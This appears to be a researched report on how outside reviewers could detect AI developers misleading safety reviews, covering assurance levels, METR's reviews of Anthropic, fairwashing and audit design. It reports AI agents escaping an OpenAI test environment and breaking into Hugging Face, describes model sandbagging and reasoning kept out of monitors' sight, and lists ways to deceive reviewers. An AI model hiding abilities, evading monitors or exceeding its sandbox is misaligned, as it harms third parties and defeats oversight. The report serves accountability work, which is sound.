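# How external reviewers could detect a developer deliberately gaming an AI safety review

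## What a safety review is and what it takes on trust

In a safety review, an outside party examines an AI developer's claims about its safeguards and the risks of its models. The reviewer can be a nonprofit, a firm or a government institute. Reviews have mostly been voluntary, but some rules now call for them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must use independent evaluators.

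The word "review" covers several kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most capable models, lists three kinds of work it does in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It evaluates models by running them on tasks and measuring what they can do. It reviews developers' risk assessments by reading the written arguments and looking for weak points. It also produces its own risk assessments, for which it gathers the evidence and reaches its own conclusions. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models.

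Model evaluations are the most familiar of these, but they leave a lot out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint (checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training), shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Results are hard to compare between assessors, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes to a lack of technical standards.

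### Reviewing an argument and building one

A developer that wants its argument reviewed submits a document like the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, completed in August. In the section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims and divides several into parts. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic gives evidence under each claim and then lists limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

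For each claim, the reviewer checks whether the evidence is complete, the reasoning holds and the claim is true. In the original version of its review, for example, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

In an independent assessment, the reviewer chooses the questions and builds a case for risk or for safety, instead of criticising a case that the developer has built. The difference matters for detecting deceit because someone who reviews the developer's argument sees mainly the evidence the developer chose to include, and a false but consistent account will tend to pass. An independent assessor can look for what the developer left out, although most of the evidence is still inside the company, which controls access to it.

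METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers also had extensive non-public data from their own separate assessment. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is hard to say whether they would have reached the same conclusions from the report alone.

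Some proposals combine the two. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer still states its safety claims, and evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them.

### The October 2025 review

METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report shows how much a fairly thorough review of an argument still takes on trust. Anthropic used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. It said Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable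 dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft that marked the passages it planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 fell below a company threshold for autonomy. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel, and METR got permission to talk with Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

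Then METR asked questions. Anthropic completed a checklist of assurances about the model, and METR pressed for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate;
- what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model;
- how it had calculated the growth in effective computing power between models;
- how far training had put pressure on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers;
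- whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or on the documents behind it.

Some answers came in writing and some in calls. METR also interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Both documents changed during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version, dated 28 October, listed 3 and 9. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards bad ends "instinctually", without writing any of it down where a monitor would see it. METR thought this unlikely and did not change its conclusion.

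Much of this review rested on Anthropic's word, although METR had more access than in any of its previous evaluations. METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective computing power, even though they were among the few redacted facts that mattered to its assessment. On whistleblowing, it relied on Anthropic's statement that the company had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risk. When METR announced the review, it said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was acting in good faith, and that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

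### Error, carelessness, deceit and the model itself

A safety review can be wrong even when the developer isn't gaming it. In 2025, METR's follow-up questions uncovered what looks like an honest error by Anthropic, which had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for voicing bad intentions may simply learn to stop voicing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company. The follow-up worked because the people who answered it were willing to find out that they had been wrong, but a company that had lied the first time could have lied again.

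A careless developer can truthfully say it found no concerning incidents because it didn't look properly or kept poor records. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, to make its statements that it had found no concerning ones more convincing.

Strategic misrepresentation is a developer's deliberate attempt to give the reviewer a false or incomplete picture. The developer can do this without saying anything false, by selectively reporting true information. Deceit is much harder to detect than a mistake because the developer can anticipate a check and prepare for it.

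Finally, a model may underperform in a test on its own initiative, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer then passes on misleading results in good faith. Anthropic argued that sandbagging would rarely help a scheming model, because a model that looks weak is used less and so has fewer chances to do harm. METR disagreed, since a model might hide its abilities while it waited for better opportunities. But if a developer trains a model to hide an ability, or notices the sandbagging and keeps quiet, the developer is deceiving the reviewer.

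Gaming a review, in METR's sense, is strategic misrepresentation by the company. Honest mistakes and deception by the model also matter to reviewers trying to detect gaming, because a developer caught lying can blame either one.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries state how much confidence their work can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a similar system for AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and the audit costs more.

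| Level | Time and access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of several versions of the model through an interface, including its chain of thought; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
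| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that the audited model is the one in use; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods |
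| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models; training data; detailed logs and accounts of computing use; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; research on model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independently selected audit teams | Checks built into the hardware; unannounced inspections; bounties for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification system itself | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

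At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They will miss abilities that only skilled elicitation (trying to get a model to show its full ability) would reveal, undisclosed models and, according to Brundage and colleagues, "any intentional concealment."

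AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, so they can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked test results, and practice that departs from policy in the areas they examine. They still assume that those areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a secret training run, a long-running concealment or a sophisticated fraud can get past them. They may catch some deceit, since cherry-picking is often deliberate and rerunning the tests can expose it whatever the motive. But a developer that knows which areas the auditors will sample can hide things in the others.

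Auditors begin to catch most concealment at AAL-3. They should notice an undisclosed major training run if they have adequate compute accounting, which checks that the company used its computing power as it says. They still depend on their monitoring tools working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a party who expects the company to exploit any opening would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

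Only AAL-4 is designed to detect active deceit. The authors borrowed from arms control verification, in which each side assumes that the other may cheat. Auditors at this level should find even fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems running without safeguards, though a new method of evasion could still defeat them. In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. At both of these levels, auditors presume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

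METR's October 2025 review does not fit the scale neatly, because METR was reviewing an argument rather than auditing a company. METR read the unredacted report, which is the sort of document AAL-2 auditors would see, but it also relied on the company's answers, which is closer to AAL-1.

### Has anyone reached level 2?

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a published audit labelled AAL-2 or higher. But reviewers have got much closer to the evidence, mainly through embedded assessments, in which they work inside the company with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI after its models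 escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

The nearest thing to AAL-2 so far is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a high level of access and drew its own conclusions. But it studied only how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover company practices more broadly. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

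Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that such access is meant to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. That would help a lot with error and carelessness, but less with a deception that managers also hide from their safety staff, because an evaluator who saw only what employees see would be deceived too.

One technique from the top of the scale has had a small trial. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two sides used hardware checks to approve the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model entered a sealed computing environment. The test covered only one model's answers, and AVERI published no safety score.

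More reviews are planned. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, although *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

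## How a developer could mislead a review, and the traces it would leave

The table lists nine ways a developer could mislead a reviewer. A deception is harder to keep secret when more employees have to know about it. Who holds the evidence also matters, because a developer can delete or withhold what is on its own servers.

| Deception | Who inside must know | Trace | Who holds the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
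| False statement | Whoever makes it, and anyone else who knows the truth | The statement, and any record that contradicts it | The reviewer has the statement; the developer usually has the contradicting record |
| Selective or late disclosure | The managers or lawyers who decide what to share and when | Drafts, dated incident tickets, messages about timing | The developer; sometimes also a victim, supplier or regulator |
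| Favourable choice among test results | The people who ran the tests and whoever chose among them | Logs of the unreported runs | The developer |
| Weak elicitation | Perhaps one manager | Prompts, tools and time limits in the test logs; stronger performance in other hands | The developer has the logs; users may see the stronger performance if the model is public |
| Substituted model | Whoever set up the reviewer's access and whoever ordered it | Server settings; answers unlike those of the real model | The developer has the settings; the reviewer and other users have the answers |
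| Training on the test | Part of the training team | Test questions in the training data; different results on fresh questions | The developer has the data; the reviewer can write fresh questions |
| Undisclosed model or training run | The training team, infrastructure staff and whoever approved the budget | Checkpoints, computing schedules, invoices, electricity use | The developer; also cloud, chip and power companies |
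| Altered records | Whoever altered them and whoever asked for it | Backups, editing histories, earlier copies | The developer; also anyone who received an earlier copy |
| Coached staff | The coaches and everyone they coached | Briefing notes; interview answers in oddly similar words | The developer or its lawyers have the notes; the reviewer has the answers |

A developer can deliberately weaken elicitation with very few accomplices. A manager who wants a low score can give the test team two days and outdated tools without telling anyone why. The logs would then show a short, poor test, as they would if the company had been in a hurry.

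A developer can train a model on the test questions so that it behaves well on a safety test or fails a test of dangerous abilities. Fresh questions may expose this, unless the training covered that whole type of question.

A large secret training run involves many people and leaves evidence with outside companies, such as cloud and power providers. But these companies don't normally take part in a safety review, and their invoices show how much computing or electricity the developer used, but not what it was for.

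Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Outsiders can rarely tell from public information alone whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases make it easier to compare the tools a reviewer might use.

In case A, a developer reports only the most favourable of several evaluation runs. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 40% of the tasks in a hacking test. It runs the test five times with different prompts and tools, and the model completes 22%, 27%, 31%, 38% and 46%. The developer reports only the 22% result and accurately describes how it did that run. Perhaps three people know about the other runs, whose logs are on the developer's servers.

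In case B, the developer gives the reviewer a weaker checkpoint than the one in use. The reviewer's interface shows the current model's name but connects to a version saved weeks before training ended. One engineer and one manager could arrange this. The server settings would reveal the substitution, and the reviewer might also detect it by comparing the checkpoint's answers with the stronger model's, if those were available.

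In case C, the developer leaves one run off the list of large training runs it gives the reviewer. The missing run used a tenth of the year's computing power and produced a model used only inside the company. Dozens of employees know about the run, and it appears in the developer's computing schedules and its suppliers' invoices.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

The developer in case B lies at least once, by passing off an old checkpoint as the current model, while the developers in cases A and C may not lie at all.

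Omissions are harder for a reviewer to detect than false statements. If a developer says that it ran an evaluation only once, a log from another run disproves the claim. But if the developer just reports a result, the reviewer has to think of looking for other runs, and can rule them out only by searching everywhere they might be recorded. The developer controls most of those places.

Leaving a run out of a report also takes less work than forging a log, because a forger has to make the log agree with the backups, the computing bills and colleagues' memories. A developer who only omits the run can leave that evidence untouched, so it is still there for a reviewer who knows to ask for it.

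An omission is also easier to explain away. The developer can say that it forgot, that nobody asked, or that it thought the other runs were faulty. Sometimes this will be true. In case A, the developer might sincerely believe that a bug had inflated the 46% figure. A reviewer can rule out some of these excuses by asking the developer to state that its list of runs is complete, because any omission would then make that statement false.

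### The Hugging Face incident

A company that discloses something late may have been hiding it or may not have known about it. OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how hard it is to tell from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which came out on 26 August, gives this sequence:

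- 8 July: AI agents running on the models exploit a flaw in an internal software server and reach the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: the agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces a security incident.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected its data.
- 19 July: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
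- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face therefore announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI says this was because it didn't connect its models with the attack until 20 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed much the same order of events from a talk OpenAI gave in early August, but he lists the first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July. This is weak confirmation because both accounts come from OpenAI. Hugging Face's records would be better evidence. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation,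 so OpenAI would have been taking a large risk if it had tried to hide its role.

Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) wrote the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They argue that the public shouldn't take OpenAI's word, partly because OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had. They have the order right, but late disclosure doesn't prove intent to mislead. If OpenAI's account is true, it told the public a day after it found out.

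OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the internal software server. They took the server offline, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

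This looks more like carelessness than concealment. It also suggests that a senior manager could have answered honestly and still been wrong, because OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

An investigator would need OpenAI's internal messages and tickets from the week after the attack to find out whether anyone there made the connection before 20 July. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research could not settle this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all three warnings and the days when OpenAI would have decided what to disclose.

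More details came out in stages. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also got into four other services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). In September, *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (The News International, 2026) reported that independent investigators had found earlier probing through two compromised user accounts. An honest investigation would also produce findings in stages, so this proves little about intent.

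Koch and his co-authors make a more serious charge, that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. If so, OpenAI knew about the incident and did not disclose it, though it may have had reasons other than concealment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

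On 16 September OpenAI set out how it would report such incidents in future and disclosed six more, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. All six involved unreleased research models or training runs, which outsiders have few other ways to learn about. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also an internal one, which OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. Nothing suggests that OpenAI hid this model from a reviewer, but the developer in case C could keep a model just as hard for outsiders to discover.

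### Fairwashing

Much of the research on deceiving auditors comes from work on algorithmic discrimination. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term in its title for promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper describes a hypothetical company that makes decisions with a complicated, biased model and has to explain them to an auditor. The company looks for a short list of if-then rules that reaches nearly the same decisions but treats people more equally, and presents the list as its explanation.

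The program LaundryML searches for lists of rules that imitate a company's model but look fairer than it is. It generates many candidates and scores each on how often it disagrees with the real model, how unfair it is and how long it is. The company can then pick whichever suits it. In one experiment, the real model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. The best list of rules agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions and had a gap of only 5.8 points. The method worked less well on data about reoffending in Florida, where the gap fell from 17 points to 8 but the rules matched only 74.8% of decisions.

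The trace is the set of decisions that don't match the rules, and an auditor needs to see the real decisions to find it. Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that the rules tended to match slightly less well for people outside the group they were built to satisfy, which might help an auditor. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that misleading explanations can also hold up on new cases and carry over to other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

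A developer could do something similar with a written risk report by choosing, from several accounts that fit most of its evidence, the one that makes the model look safest.

### Giving the auditor different answers

A company can also behave well only where the auditor is looking, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests. Meta's handling of scam ads is a more ambiguous example. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library to see how well it dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The deletions made the regulators' sample cleaner than the platform as a whole. A former Meta fraud investigator called the practice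 "regulatory theatre". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta rejected that description and said the removals came from genuine enforcement.

Several research groups have studied what an auditor can do about this if it can only send questions to a model and read the answers. They mostly consider models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and an auditor who measures the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants.

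A company may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the example of an auditor who sends 400 questions, half about each group, to a company whose rates for the two groups differ by one percentage point more than the limit allows. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by changing two. To detect this, the auditor can include check questions whose true answers it already knows. If k of the n questions are checks, the company changes m answers, and each check has a probability q of going unrecognised, the auditor catches the company with probability 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ. In the example, with five check questions and q at 0.8, that probability is about 2%.

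Choosing audit questions carefully may not help an auditor catch manipulation. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that switches models after an audit but makes sure the new model gives the same answers to the audit questions. They proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random, because the answer to one question puts no limit on the answers to the others. They took this as a reason to give regulators more than the ability to query a model.

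The auditor does better with information the company can't see. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) gives the auditor a reference set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor checks that the company's answers are fair and that they are close enough to the reference set to be believable. A company that knows the reference set can always find answers that pass both checks, but if the set is private, the company has to guess. Its best approach is then to change as few of its real answers as possible, and it may still be caught because its answers are too far from the reference set.

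Hiding the questions works on the same principle. In the protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the company answers many more questions than the auditor needs. The auditor then reads a random sample of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor read. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify answers across the whole set, including some extra in case the sample is unfavourable. In calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection without the auditor reading any more answers. But where one group made up only about 8% of the cases, the chance of detection stayed very small even with 50 check questions.

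A second source of answers can also help an auditor detect manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on an interface run by the company cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness limit, however many questions the auditor asks. The paper therefore adds a source outside the company's control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In a test on census data, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. But the auditor has to estimate independently how often the sources would disagree by accident, because a company that supplied this figure could set it high enough to cover its manipulation.

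With language models, researchers have mostly worried about companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that swap models at random or evade benchmark tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider that recognises test questions could send only those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to look for substitution from the returned text alone, by working out how likely the advertised model would have been to produce it. The auditor needs that model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Detection is hardest when the provider swaps only a small share of the answers.

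Case B reverses this fraud by giving the reviewer the weaker model and everyone else the stronger one. A private answer key is less useful here than in a fairness audit, because a weak model and a strong one trained to fail can give the same wrong answer. The reviewer needs independent access to the stronger model, such as through an ordinary customer's account. If only the developer's staff can use that model, the reviewer cannot establish that it exists by questioning the weaker checkpoint.

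## Agreeing terms that leave the reviewer free to find and report deceit

A reviewer who wants the server settings in case B, or the logs of the unreported runs in case A, has to get them from the developer. A developer with something to hide will refuse unless it has already promised to hand them over. So the two sides should settle six matters before the reviewer sees any evidence:

- who chooses the reviewer;
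- who pays;
- what the reviewer may demand to see;
- who picks the samples and the people to interview;
- who may cut or block the report;
- what happens if the developer refuses a request or contradicts itself.

There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The nearest thing to a common list of terms is the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed in September.

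### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good experimental evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from pollution auditing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. There were some safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000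 for a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, which the researchers picked at random, the rules changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
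2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

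Towards the end, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference held up when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets, so the new terms had changed how the same auditors behaved.

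The plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though there is weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They think the changes depend on each other, because a higher fee without repeat checks leaves room for bribes, and repeat checks achieve less if a plant can still pick an auditor known to be lenient. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

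### What carries over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat misreported on their clients' behalf, whereas in cases A, B and C the developer deceives the reviewer. Independence would give the reviewer more reason to look hard and less reason to keep quiet, but it wouldn't by itself expose any of those three deceptions.

Random assignment is difficult because only a handful of organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and a developer could be on good terms with all of them. Gujarat, by comparison, had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. But a regulator, or somebody else other than the developer, could still choose the reviewer. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, so that a developer cannot rely on one lenient reviewer.

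Payment is at least as difficult. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Forum's letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the following year. Plants in Gujarat could do the same with their auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient. A long contract that the developer can't end early would help. The letter also rules out other significant business between evaluator and developer, a condition that a consultancy selling help with AI may struggle to meet.

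A central pool would do little for METR, which takes no payment from developers but depends on them for access. A developer can withdraw that access, much as a factory could withdraw its custom. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also suspects that the arrangement is an attempt to evade oversight, which is hard to reconcile with METR's published criticisms of Anthropic. But Gyges is right about revocable access, and the remedy is a fixed term during which the developer may not end the review without a public explanation.

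Repeat checks transfer best to AI safety reviews. A second organisation could redo a random fifth of the first reviewer's tests and interviews. If a repeat always exposed a false finding, a reviewer who falsified five findings would have about a 67% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8⁵). However, the second organisation would usually need the developer's help, whereas the engineering colleges could measure the smoke and waste water themselves. If the developer in case B gave both reviewers the same weak checkpoint, both would get the same wrong results.

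### Access, samples and interviewees

The Forum's letter asks for the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Anthropic has granted some of this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it has provided workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools to a METR team.

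A contract that promises "all documents relevant to the review" lets the developer decide what is relevant. In case C, the reviewer would do better with a right to the records of every training run above an agreed size, and to whatever else is necessary to check that the list of runs is complete. Defining the model by its ability rather than its name also helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, each company gave access to its most capable internal models. If the hidden model in case C were the developer's most capable, leaving it out would break such a term.

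The pilot was also meant to be repeated on a regular schedule instead of before each release, which gives a developer less control over when reviews happen.

The reviewer should pick the samples and give the developer no advance notice of them. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of ordinary audit visits in advance and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, but they had no warning of the repeat checks. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, similarly requires financial auditors to make some of their choices unpredictable to the client. An AI reviewer could ask for a list of all evaluation runs and all employees on the relevant teams, choose from both at random, and name the choices on the day. The reviewer can also interview people the developer suggests, but shouldn't count them as part of the sample.

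### Who may cut or block the report

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that these staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told its readers this and advised them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

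Evidence that a developer has lied will nearly always be non-public, so a right like OpenAI's covers the findings that matter most here. An informal understanding gives the reviewer little protection, because a developer facing such a finding would have a strong reason to invoke the contract.

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR had published a month earlier, came with better terms in one respect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none of them had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. But METR also described several limits on its freedom:

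- A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

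For a reviewer looking for deceit, letting a developer leave silently may be worse than giving it a veto. A developer that noticed METR was close to uncovering deceit could have left without outsiders ever knowing it had taken part. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did this. A better contract would name the participants publicly at the start, or let the reviewer announce that a company has left and at what stage.

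METR defends these compromises. It called the pilot a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that had required companies' approval, and in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol it supported trying out evaluations "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". It also said it offered the silent exit partly because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. This implies that companies would grant less access on tougher terms.

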